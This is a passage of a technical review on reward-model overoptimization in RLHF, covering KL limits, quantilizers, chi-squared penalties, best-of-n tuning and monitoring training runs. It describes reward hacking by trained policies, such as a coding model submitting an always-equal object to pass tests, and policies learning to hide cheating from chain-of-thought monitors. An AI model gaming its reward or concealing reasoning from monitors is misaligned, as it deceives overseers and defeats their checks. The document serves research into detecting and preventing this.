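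The experiments tested only the part of the formula that concerns data. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward, trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, and recorded the highest gold reward over all values of n. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak and $\log M$ explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fit slightly better. Growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fit much worse. The experiments strongly support diminishing returns to preference data, but they included no human labels or policy training and did not test the recommended KL budget.

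### When a small KL divergence allows a huge reward

A KL limit can fail completely if the reward model gives extreme scores too often. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of a reward above $M$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $M$.

Suppose the base model's responses score above $M$ with probability $M^{-2}$, which is one in a trillion at $M = 10^6$. A policy copies the base model but gives these responses a total probability of 0.1%. Its mean reward rises by at least 1,000. If $q$ is their base probability and $a$ their new one, the KL divergence is approximately

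$$a\log\frac{a}{q} = 0.001 \times \log 10^9 \approx 0.02 \text{ nats}.$$

At $M = 10^9$, a probability of one in a million gives the same gain with a KL divergence of about 0.00003 nats. Any KL limit above zero therefore allows an arbitrarily high mean reward. The policy still writes the base model's responses at least 99.9% of the time, so its gold reward may be no higher than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

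Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL limit does bound the mean reward when the reward is light-tailed. For example, if the probability of a reward above $M$ were $e^{-M}$, moving 0.1% of the policy's probability above $10^6$ would take about 1,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the reward error is light-tailed and independent of a light-tailed gold reward with no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the expected gold reward indefinitely.

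The independence condition matters a lot. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the gold reward is standard normal and the reward model makes errors only on mediocre responses, those with a gold reward between −1 and 1. The errors have a mean of zero, a standard deviation of 2 and light tails, but a score above 10 is still far more likely to come from a large error on a mediocre response than from an excellent response. They think dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall.

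To see which case applies in practice, they tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. The scores of random token sequences also looked roughly normal for the smaller model, but the results for the larger model were ambiguous.

They also searched for token sequences with very high scores from the larger model. Using the best one 1% of the time would move the policy about 13 nats from Llama and raise the mean reward by less than 0.03. That gain is so small for such a large divergence that the KL penalty would work well against that sequence. However, a stronger search might find higher scores, and light-tailed rewards make light-tailed errors likely but not certain.

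The theorem also shows only that the bad policy exists. As with other very rare failures, ordinary training is unlikely to find it. Clipping the reward removes the risk, since a bounded reward can't have a heavy tail. A developer could clip it at the 99.9th percentile of the base model's scores, but the reward would no longer reflect any real differences in quality above that point.

### Capping how much more common a response can become

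A quantilizer ranks responses by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$ of a trusted distribution. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper. The abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

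With the base model as the trusted distribution, each response in the top fraction becomes $1/q$ times as likely, and every other response gets probability zero. For any nonnegative cost $c(y)$, the expected harm is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] = \sum_y \pi(y)c(y) \;\le\; \frac1q\sum_y \pi_0(y)c(y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]}{q}.$$

A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% does at most 100 times the base model's expected harm. The bound doesn't depend on the reward model or the detector, so it holds even when both fail together.

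A quantilizer achieves the highest expected proxy reward of any rule with the same guarantee. The guarantee must hold for every possible cost, including one that falls on a single response, so no response's probability can grow by more than a factor of $1/q$. Raising the probabilities of the top-scoring responses by that full factor, as a quantilizer does, gives the highest expected proxy reward within this limit.

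Best-of-n has a similar cap. It makes the response at percentile $u$ of the proxy reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely, so no response becomes more than $n$ times as likely. Best-of-100 therefore has the same harm bound as sampling from the top 1%, but the response it picks is at the 99th percentile on average, rather than the 99.5th.

A KL budget has no such cap. The table shows how common a joint failure could become if the base model writes it once in 10,000 responses. The chi-squared penalty in the third row is explained below.

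| Limit | Largest increase in a response's probability | Failure rate at worst |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | 100 times | 1% |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 100 times | 1% |
| Chi-squared penalty with weight 0.01, rewards from 0 to 1 | 101 times | 1% |
| KL budget of 4.6 nats | No fixed limit | 57% |

The quantilizer in the table is also 4.6 nats from the base model, so the difference comes from how each limit lets the policy distribute its probability.

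The guarantee depends on the quality of the base model. If the base model writes a harmful response 1% of the time, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ could write it every time. And if the base model's probability of writing a good response is much lower than $q$, most of the quantilizer's responses will not be good.

The chi-squared divergence measures the same growth in probability as an average. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, define it as

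$$\chi^2 = \frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[(w-1)^2\big], \qquad w(y) = \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

It limits reward error in a way that KL divergence doesn't. Let $e(y)$ be the size of the reward model's error and $\varepsilon$ its root-mean-square value on the base model's responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w\,e] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^2]} = \varepsilon\sqrt{1+2\chi^2}.$$

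So if the reward model is accurate on the base model's responses and $\chi^2$ is small, the average error under the new policy is small too. In the heavy-tail example, the KL divergence was only 0.02 nats, but $\chi^2$ is about $a^2/2q$, or 500,000. It stays at 500,000 if $M$ rises to $10^9$ and $a$ falls to one in a million, so the policy can't get the extra reward while keeping $\chi^2$ small. The error bound requires $\varepsilon$ to be finite, which it may not be with such a heavy tail, and Huang and colleagues assume bounded rewards.

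If a penalty of $\beta\chi^2$ replaces the KL penalty, the optimal policy is

$$\pi(y) = \pi_0(y)\,\max\!\Big(0,\, \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ is here a threshold that makes the probabilities sum to 1. A response's probability grows in proportion to its reward above the threshold, instead of exponentially. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, no response can become more than 11 times as likely. Under a KL penalty with the same coefficient, the factor can approach 22,000.

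A chi-squared penalty may be hard to estimate during reinforcement learning. For a long response, $w$ is a product over hundreds of tokens, so a few samples with very large values can dominate the average. Selecting among responses from the fixed base model avoids this problem.

### Inference-time methods with guarantees

Huang and colleagues use the chi-squared bound to explain why best-of-n gets worse. Ignoring constants, they show that its gold reward falls short of that of a comparison policy $\pi^*$ by at most

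$$\frac{R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt n.$$

$R$ is the largest possible reward, and $C$ is the average of $\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)$ over responses from $\pi^*$, which is large if the base model rarely writes what $\pi^*$ writes. The first term shrinks as $n$ grows because more draws make it more likely that the candidates include a good response. The second term grows with $n$ because best-of-n can raise the probability of a badly overrated response by a factor of $n$.

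The best n grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$, so halving the reward model's error $\varepsilon$ raises it by about 60%. Even with that n, the shortfall can be of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. Huang and colleagues prove that their alternative, *InferenceTimePessimism*, reduces the shortfall to order $\varepsilon$, which no method can improve on in the worst case. For an error of 0.01, the two shortfalls are 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constant factors.

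The method samples from the chi-squared policy without training. It draws $N$ responses and uses their rewards to estimate the threshold $\lambda$. It then accepts responses at random, with probability proportional to their reward above the threshold, and returns the first one it accepts. Once $N$ is large enough, more draws only improve the approximation, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as $N$ grows. About $R/\beta$ draws are enough, up to a logarithmic factor, whereas the same approach with a KL penalty could need $e^{R/\beta}$.

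In tests with a small open language model and up to 8,192 draws, the method helped most when the reward model was weak. On grade-school math with the weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered the base model's accuracy by 5.6%, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n gained 13.1% and the new method 12.4%. These results use the best value of $\beta$ for each case, and many of the differences were within the margin of error. Choosing $\beta$ as the theory prescribes requires knowing $\varepsilon$ and $C$.

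Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, instead keep best-of-n and look for the best n. They argue that the expected gold reward changes direction at most once as n grows, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If this is right, a developer who finds a peak can stop searching, because no other n gives a higher expected gold reward.

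The theorem is stated for any bounded, nonnegative gold reward, which is too broad. If the average gold reward at proxy percentile $u$ is $u - 1.68u^2 + 0.825u^3$, best-of-n gives an average gold reward of 0.157 at 2 draws, 0.142 at 20 and 0.145 in the limit, so the curve turns twice. The theorem holds if the gold reward changes direction at most once as the proxy percentile increases. A developer who isn't sure this condition holds should check a wide range of n.

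Their method, *HedgeTune*, needs one set of responses with both proxy and gold scores. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and finds where the expected gold reward stops rising:

$$\int_0^1 u_g(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0,$$

where $u_g(u)$ is the average gold reward at percentile $u$. This is the derivative of the expected gold reward with respect to n, so one labeled set serves for every n.

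They also tune soft best-of-n, which picks among n candidates at random but favors higher scores. In a test where the proxy ranked the top 5% of responses in reverse order, the tuned version earned about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. When a proxy was wrong throughout, the best setting was to ignore it.

Another variant, best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of candidates. Its output distribution is almost identical to that of the ideal KL-regularized policy, with a gap of at most 0.007 nats when rewards are uniformly distributed. A developer can therefore preview the gold reward under several KL penalties before training a policy. The preview covers only the few nats of KL divergence that sampling can reach, and a trained policy may behave differently.

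### Setting the limit without seeing the gold reward

In practice, developers have to set the limit using a small number of careful labels, from people or from a stronger judge whose errors are likely to differ from the reward model's. They should label the cases that affect the choice of limit.

Developers can set a cap for severe failures using only labels on the base model's responses. If raters find no severe failures in 3,000 random samples, the 95% upper confidence limit on the base rate is about 0.1%. A developer who can accept a 5% failure rate can then let optimization raise the probability of any response by up to a factor of 50, which means best-of-50 or a random choice from the top 2%. This requires no assumption about the reward model or the detector, as long as raters can recognize the failure and the prompts resemble those in deployment. The cap will often be stricter than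 necessary because it assumes that every failure ranks near the top.

To find the n with the highest average gold reward, the developer needs labels near the top of the ranking. In best-of-1,000, half the selected responses come from the top 0.07%, and a random sample of 1,000 labeled responses would probably include at most one of these. It's better to draw many responses to each prompt, score them all with the penalized reward, and label a larger share of the high-ranking ones. The developer can then weight the labels to correct for the uneven sampling.

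Extrapolating from a small n can save labels but gives a rough answer. In the example with a peak at 1,400 draws, suppose a developer measures the gain at 16 and 100 draws and overestimates the second by 0.05, a typical error for 400 labels if the gold reward's standard deviation is 1. The fitted curve then puts the peak at about 35,000 draws. Using that many would lose only 5% of the gain if the smooth curve still held, but would greatly increase the chance of selecting a rare joint failure. When two values of n look about equally good, the smaller one is safer and takes less compute.

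For reinforcement learning, the developer can save checkpoints at regular intervals and have raters compare responses from successive ones. If raters stop preferring the later checkpoints, it makes sense to stop at the earlier one. With 400 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 2.5 percentage points, so a true win rate of 52% would be hard to distinguish from no improvement. Khalaf and colleagues similarly suggest an ordinary search over settings when only preference data are available. Because of the optimizer's curse, the developer should use new labels for the final estimate of the chosen checkpoint's quality.

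Developers should set the limit using the same penalty and training method as the main run. A novelty penalty like that of Yu and colleagues can move the peak in gold reward by flattening the decline, and a larger reward model can also move the peak. A single limit also averages over prompts. Huang and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to know the safe n for each prompt, but a developer who labels hard and easy prompts separately may find that the hard ones need a much lower limit.

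## Choosing between a tighter limit and a stronger detector

A developer who keeps finding joint failures in tests can make the policy less likely to produce them by either optimizing less or improving the detector. The two options are easiest to compare for failures that score higher than every good answer even after the penalty.

### The exchange rate in best-of-n

Suppose the base model writes such failures with a total probability of $q$. Best-of-n returns one whenever the $n$ candidates include at least one, which happens with probability

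$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With $q = 0.0001$, this gives the earlier figures of 5% of prompts at 512 draws and 63% at 10,000. For small $q$, the result depends almost entirely on the product $nq$. A detector that misses a tenth as many failures therefore allows ten times as many draws at the same risk, which adds only 2.3 nats.

Those 2.3 nats can still be worth having. In the earlier example where gold reward and error have equal variance, going from 100 to 1,000 draws raises the winner's average gold reward from 1.77 to 2.29, but with the old detector it also raises the failure rate from 1% to 9.5%. The extra failures cancel the gain if each is about 6 points worse than the response it replaces. If they are less bad than that, a developer who cares only about the average should take the extra draws even without a better detector.

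The tradeoff is different when small errors are spread over many responses. Afrin and Shihab prove that the best of $n$ responses is overrated on average by at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$, apart from any constant offset, where $v$ is a variance-like limit on the errors. Halving $v$ lets the developer square $n$, for instance from 100 to 10,000, without changing the bound. But rare failures make $v$ much larger than the ordinary variance. An error of 4 points on one response in 10,000 adds only 0.0016 to the variance but requires a $v$ of about 0.87.

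### The exchange rate for a trained policy

A trained policy can learn to write a failure every time. The least costly way is to copy the base model but keep only the failures, which makes each of them $1/q$ times as likely. The log-probability ratio is then the same for every response the policy writes, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \log\frac1q.$$

For $q = 0.0001$ this is 9.2 nats, and a tenfold cut in $q$ again adds 2.3. Best-of-10,000 also stays within 9.2 nats, by a bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), but it returns a failure on only 63% of prompts. The usual KL formula can also overstate the divergence of best-of-n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples in which the true divergence levels off as $n$ grows. If the failure is a single response, the true divergence stays below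 9.2 nats, while the formula gives 10.5 at 100,000 draws.

The calculation assumes that failures have probability $q$ on every prompt, that they outscore everything else, and that training can find this policy. The last assumption is the most doubtful for a short run.

A budget below 9.2 nats doesn't rule the failures out. A detector that makes them ten times rarer lowers the worst-case failure rate at 4.6 nats only from 57% to 46%, but it cuts the failure rate of best-of-100 from 1% to 0.1%. A developer who wants a guarantee therefore gains more from a better detector when the limit is a cap on $n$ than when it is a budget in nats.

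With a KL penalty instead of a budget, the failure's lead in penalized reward matters too. In the ideal policy that Hahami and colleagues start from, the odds of a failure against a good answer are

$$\frac{q}{p}\,e^{g/\beta},$$

where $p$ is the base probability of a good answer and $g$ is the failure's lead. With $p = 0.5$, $q = 0.0001$ and $g = 1$, failures outnumber good answers once $\beta$ falls below 0.117. Making them ten times rarer lowers that threshold to 0.092, and halving their lead lowers it to 0.059. So in reinforcement learning, a detector that penalizes every failure a little can be worth more than one that removes nine in ten and leaves the rest untouched. In best-of-n, halving the lead achieves nothing, because the failure still ranks first.

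### What each option gives up

A cap on $n$ requires no knowledge of the failures, so it works even against those nobody has thought of. The same is true of a KL limit, except when reward errors are heavy-tailed. But limits hold back good novel responses as much as bad ones, because they measure only the change from the base model.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested a detector that avoids this. They trained the reward model to predict the next token in its preference data as well as the score. A response counts as unsupported if it contains a token with zero predicted probability at that point, or in practice a probability below some cutoff, since language models give every token some probability. Among responses collected during policy training, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons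 for supported responses and 58.1% for unsupported ones.

Their training method, BSPO, gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged. With proxy models of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, the gold reward kept rising under BSPO, while most of the alternatives overoptimized, including ensembles of four reward models. BSPO also avoided overoptimization at larger KL divergences than those where KL penalties failed. A KL limit tight enough to prevent overoptimization would have excluded these better policies.

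The gold model in these experiments also labeled the preference data, so results with real raters might be less favorable. The detector also leaves many errors uncorrected. The proxy was wrong on about 24% of the supported comparisons, where BSPO adds no penalty by design.

Unknown failures limit how much any detector can achieve. Suppose known types of failure make up 90% of $q$. Retraining on attacks like those from Adv-RM might eliminate all of them, which would cut $q$ to a tenth of its value. Further work on those types would not reduce $q$ any more, and the unknown failures that remain would still limit $n$.

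### Combining a limit with a penalty

In the best direct comparison, by Coste and colleagues, conservative ensembles needed a KL coefficient one-twentieth as large as a single reward model did. The ensembles matched or beat the single model at every coefficient tested, and their advantage was largest at small coefficients. With noisy labels, the plain average of the ensemble did best at a coefficient of 0.1.

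Their best-of-n results also give evidence about $q$. The experiments used up to 12,500 draws, and with that many, a failure with a one-in-10,000 chance per draw would appear at least once on 71% of prompts. The gold reward did not fall under the conservative rules, so either failures that beat every good answer were much rarer than that, or the gold model also overrated them.

Theory also suggests that a penalty matters less when the limit is tight. With the variance weight of $1/(2\beta)$ that Hahami and colleagues derive, the penalty divides a response's odds by $e^{\sigma^2/2\beta^2}$. For a variance of 0.1, this factor is 3.5 at $\beta = 0.2$ and about 150 at the looser limit of $\beta = 0.1$. A developer can also tune the variance weight and $\beta$ separately.

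Zhai and colleagues also keep the two terms apart in training. They put only the uncertainty penalty into the reward and minimize the squared log-probability ratio directly. The squared ratio is never negative, so it avoids the bonus that the usual KL term can give to bad responses.

### Whether too much caution can backfire

A tight limit might do harm if training later continues from the limited policy, as Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in the workshop paper *Pessimism's Paradox*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. A coefficient in DPO sets how closely the policy stays to its starting point. They then trained three such policies online on math problems, using the average score of three reward models.

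| DPO coefficient | Disagreement between reward models | Accumulated damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

The damage measure divides proxy reward and accuracy by their starting values, then adds up the amounts by which scaled reward exceeds scaled accuracy. By this measure, the most cautious policy exploited the reward models fastest and did the most damage. Sahoo and colleagues fit a curve to the three points and put the optimal coefficient at 1.082. The fitted damage passes 1.5 times its value at the lowest setting there, so the coefficient reflects a tolerance they chose rather than a minimum.

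The evidence is weak. A curve with three free parameters can fit three points exactly, and three values fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The KL coefficient in online training also rose with the DPO coefficient, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of earlier caution. Sahoo and colleagues blame lower entropy, but the three policies had almost the same entropy, and the proof in their appendix implies that more caution raises it.

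The ordering may be an artifact of the damage measure. The gap for the least cautious policy fell as low as −3 million, probably because its measured accuracy started at zero and the calculation divides by that value. Any later correct answer would then make the gap very negative, which the measure counts as no damage.

So 1.082 is not a setting to copy. Their broader advice to calibrate caution instead of maximizing it has better support, because Coste and colleagues lost gold reward at a coefficient of 0.2. *UNIQ* (2026) adds some evidence from simulated robot control, where it replaces a fixed level of caution with one based on local uncertainty. The gains were largest where data coverage varied most. *UNIQ*'s calibration guarantee holds only at the time of calibration, so developers using this approach need to recalibrate as the policy changes.

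### Collecting new labels as the policy moves

A developer can collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimize again. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2022 because their reward models lacked data on high-scoring responses. They restarted the policy from the demonstration-tuned model for each round.

New labels can reveal failures that nobody anticipated, but the policy has to start failing first. A set of 2,000 base-model responses has about an 18% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses. Once the policy produces that failure 10% of the time, 2,000 of its responses include about 200 examples.

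Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi measured the effect over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label responses to 1,000 prompts per round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once KL divergence passed about 200 nats. In the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence when they restarted the policy each round. Each round closed less of the gap between proxy and gold reward than the one before, and gains leveled off after about three. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

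Reward models trained on just the latest comparisons did much better than the first-round model, which was trained on equally many, so the benefit didn't come only from having more data. Models trained on all the comparisons so far did best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did not significantly improve on using the latest one.

If each round continues from the previous policy, KL divergence accumulates and entropy falls. Policies trained this way overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover. Their average gold reward was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting was more reliable, although it limits how far the policy can improve. A developer who wants to continue from the last policy should therefore stop each round early.

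Real raters can also approve an exploit, unlike a simulated gold model, whose scores define what counts as an exploit. Replacing raters with automatic comparisons carries a similar risk. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) retrains the reward model on comparisons between responses from the updated and previous policies. If the labels assume that the updated policy's responses are better, a response that uses a new exploit is labeled as preferred. The final reward model beat GPT-4o on RewardBench, but that benchmark doesn't test for this problem.

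Fresh labels don't remove the need for a limit. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes fifteen versions of a social chatbot at Meta, with new data for each. Of the eight versions deployed after launch, all but version 12 increased user engagement. The reward model scored version 12's responses higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of user prompts, compared with 50 to 65% for successful versions, but one measure of engagement fell by 2.9%. The team then capped this win rate at 65%, with a target of 60%, and the next three versions increased engagement again. The cap is based on few deployments, and engagement can rise without responses getting better, so other developers would need to find their own threshold.

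### Matching the choice to the task

The cost of labels determines whether relabeling is practical. If nobody can observe quality, there is no way to test a detector, which favors a tight limit. The harm from one bad output determines whether a low average failure rate is good enough.

For severe harms, neither a limit nor a detector may be enough. Suppose a developer serves a million responses using best-of-16 and wants to expect at most one failure. After the penalty, $q$ must be below about 6 in 100 million. To show this by random sampling, the developer would have to label about 48 million samples and find no failures. The developer would instead have to check each output before use or not use the system for the task.

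| Cost of careful labels | Can people or programs check quality? | Harm of one bad output | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes, easily | Small | Relabel each round and set the limit near the measured peak in gold reward |
| Low | Yes, easily | Severe | Check every output before use and cap $n$ |
| High | Yes, with effort | Small | Combine a penalty with a small KL coefficient, and spend labels on the highest-ranked responses |
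| High | Yes, with effort | Severe | Set a low cap on $n$ from the base model's failure rate, and have experts check outputs before use |
| Low or high | No | Small | Keep a tight limit and don't loosen it because a detector reports low risk |
| Low or high | No | Severe | Don't optimize against this reward model |

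## Telling during a run whether the penalty still works

A penalty that passed its tests before training can stop working partway through, because the policy's responses keep changing. To notice this, a developer can record four traces at regular checkpoints:

1. The proxy reward, before subtracting the penalty.
2. The penalty, both as an average and as the share of responses above a high threshold.
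3. The score of a reward model that has no influence on training.
4. Judgments of quality from raters who don't know which checkpoint wrote a response, or from a program if the task has checkable answers.

The training code needs to log the proxy reward and the penalty separately. If it logs only the penalized reward, nobody can tell whether an increase comes from a rising proxy reward or a falling penalty.

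### Reading the traces together

The first two traces take almost no extra work to record, but they look the same whether the policy has really improved or there is a joint failure. Suppose a policy always writes the good and familiar response from the earlier invented example, which has a proxy reward of 2.0 and a penalty of 0.2. If it then learns to write the bad and unflagged response 10% of the time, the average proxy reward rises to 2.1 and the penalty stays at 0.2, while the gold reward falls from 2.0 to 1.7. A policy whose familiar answers really improved by 0.1 would produce the same two traces.

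*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) similarly argues that the reward and KL curves on a standard training dashboard don't show the decline, so detecting it takes a separate evaluation. It adds that production teams frequently skip that evaluation or run it only on the final checkpoint.

| Proxy reward | Penalty | Held-out score | Blind judgments | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Low and steady | Better | Better | Real improvement |
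| Rises | Low and steady | Flat or worse | Worse | Joint failure that the held-out model exposes |
| Rises | Low and steady | Better | Worse | Joint failure that also fools the held-out model |
| Rises | Rises | Flat or worse | Worse | The detector works, but its weight is too small |
| Rises | Rises | Better | Better | Good responses that look unfamiliar |
| Flat | Falls | Flat | Flat or worse | The policy is lowering the penalty instead of improving |

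The third row is most likely when the held-out model learned from the same preference data as the reward model.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes one way to combine traces, which is to subtract the gap between the proxy reward and an independent score at the start of training from the current gap, so that an existing offset doesn't count as exploitation. The result depends on the units of both scores, so the developer should also plot each score separately. A growing gap alone is a poor reason to stop, since the gap would also grow if the proxy reward rose by 2 points and the gold reward by 1.

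The choice of independent score matters too. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained policies on a reward with a known flaw. One language model judge scored each response, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had some irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. After training, the policy that learned to praise itself had dropped from 31.7 to 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark. Its score on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses a language model to compare responses, went from 10.3 to 10.5, so a developer who tracked only Arena-Hard would have missed the damage.

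### What blind judgments cost

Suppose raters compare each checkpoint's responses with those of a fixed reference, such as the base model, and the developer wants to tell a win rate of 60% from one of 50%. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, each checkpoint needs about

$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = 7.84\times\frac{0.25+0.24}{0.01} \approx 385$$

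comparisons. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so two checkpoints take nearly 780 comparisons.

Testing the two checkpoints directly against each other requires fewer comparisons than testing each against the reference, because only one win rate is unknown. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if one checkpoint beats the reference 50% of the time and another beats it 60% of the time, the second also beats the first 60% of the time.

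| True win rate, against 50% | Comparisons at each checkpoint, using a reference | Direct comparisons, in total |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 93 | 47 |
| 60% | 388 | 194 |
| 55% | 1,565 | 783 |

Comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one can miss a slow decline. If a checkpoint wins 45% of the time against the one before it, 194 comparisons have a 28% chance of detecting the drop. After four such drops, the policy wins only 31% of the time against the checkpoint where the decline began. The developer should also compare each new checkpoint with an early one, since 194 comparisons with that one would almost certainly detect the accumulated decline.

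Testing many checkpoints makes a false alarm more likely. When nothing is wrong, ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Using a 0.5% level for each test lowers that chance to about 5%, but it raises the number of comparisons needed for each test from 388 to about 660.

### Which responses to label

Random samples show how good the policy is on average, but the developer should again use some of the labels on the responses with the highest penalized rewards, where joint failures tend to be. Ranking responses within each prompt helps find these failures, because an overrated answer to a hard question may score below an ordinary answer to an easy one.

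Suppose the policy has written 100,000 responses since the last checkpoint, and ten of them are joint failures that all rank in the top 1%. A random sample of 200 from all the responses has a 2% chance of including at least one joint failure, while a random sample of 200 from the top 1% has about an 89% chance.

Both samples are likely to miss a rarer failure. If it occurs once in a million responses, there is a 90% chance that the 100,000 contain none, yet a service that answers a million requests a day would average one a day. The top sample also misses failures that earn only ordinary scores, even if they are more common. Labels collected during the run therefore can't replace a deliberate search for joint failures or, where a single failure would be severe, checks on each output.

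### Keeping a check independent

A check is no longer independent once it influences what the policy learns. If the developer adds the held-out model's score to the reward, that model becomes another member of the ensemble, and the policy can exploit its errors.

Using a check to choose checkpoints has a weaker version of this effect. Suppose twenty checkpoints are equally good and raters make 400 comparisons for each. The standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so the highest of the twenty win rates will be about 4.7 points too high on average. This is the optimizer's curse again, and fresh comparisons correct it. If the developer instead chooses the checkpoint that a held-out reward model scores highest, it will tend to be one with a habit that the model scores too highly. Fresh responses don't correct this error, because the model will score the habit too highly in them as well. The developer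 can use one set of checks for decisions during the run and save another, with different prompts and a different reward model, for a single evaluation at the end.

Even a check that stays out of training can become less accurate as the policy's responses change. Developers can avoid this problem by testing the policy where a known exploit can't work. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong and colleagues disabled the loophole when they measured performance after training, so the policy could get credit only for solving the task. When developers know of a loophole, this test makes a good fourth trace.

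Some AI companies try to keep a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, as an independent check. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. One of its guidelines, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not see the chain of thought. If graders lowered the reward for reasoning that mentioned cheating, the policy could learn to cheat without mentioning it, leaving less evidence for a monitor that reads the reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company also measures during training how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behavior.

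Developers have broken this rule by accident. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, graders had access to the chain of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models, and Anthropic made the same mistake. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which found no clear loss of monitorability. Because such accidents happen, a written policy is not enough, and developers should have software check what each grader receives.

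### Early indicators and false alarms

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, claims that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. The signs include a steady fall in the policy's entropy, a shrinking spread of rewards, and sudden jumps in KL divergence or gradient size. Tracking them takes little compute and helps catch collapse and instability. But a policy that gradually adopts a style the reward model overrates may cause no jump, and its reward curve may keep rising.

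In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tested whether a policy's answers to questions about its reward change during training. They trained coding models against an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes. The pass rate on these proxy tests rose to 86%, while the pass rate on the full tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. At each checkpoint, they showed the policy the same set of solutions and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether it would pass the proxy tests, and why a wrong solution might pass. Two other language models scored the answers.

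These scores rose before hacking became sustained. Checkpoints with high scores went on to hack heavily, even when little hacking was visible at the time. The direct questions also revealed more than the policy's chain of thought did.

In their example, the policy at step 40 submits an object that tests as equal to anything instead of sorting a list, but the average pass rate on the full tests didn't peak until about step 100. The fourth trace can therefore keep rising after an exploit has started to spread, so reading some of the top-scoring responses is useful even while the average improves.

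Wang and colleagues measured how accurately monitors can identify when hacking starts. They counted hacking as started once both the gap between the flawed and clean scores and the share of high-scoring responses with the rewarded feature had passed a threshold. Six of their eight settings led to hacking, which started between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start earlier when the feature already accompanied good answers. In five of the six runs, use of the feature then rose by at least 40% within 100 steps, so checks 100 steps apart could miss the exploit until it was already widespread.

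Their monitoring agent had access only to the prompts, responses, rubrics and flawed scores. It dated the start of hacking to within 16 steps in five runs and was 82 steps late in the sixth. Because it compares early responses with later ones, it needs data from after hacking starts, so it can diagnose hacking quickly but can't warn of it in advance. Simpler monitors that read the reasoning one step at a time missed three of the six runs, and one raised an alarm 146 steps too early. Since all six runs ended in hacking, the comparison doesn't show how often any of these monitors would interrupt a healthy run.

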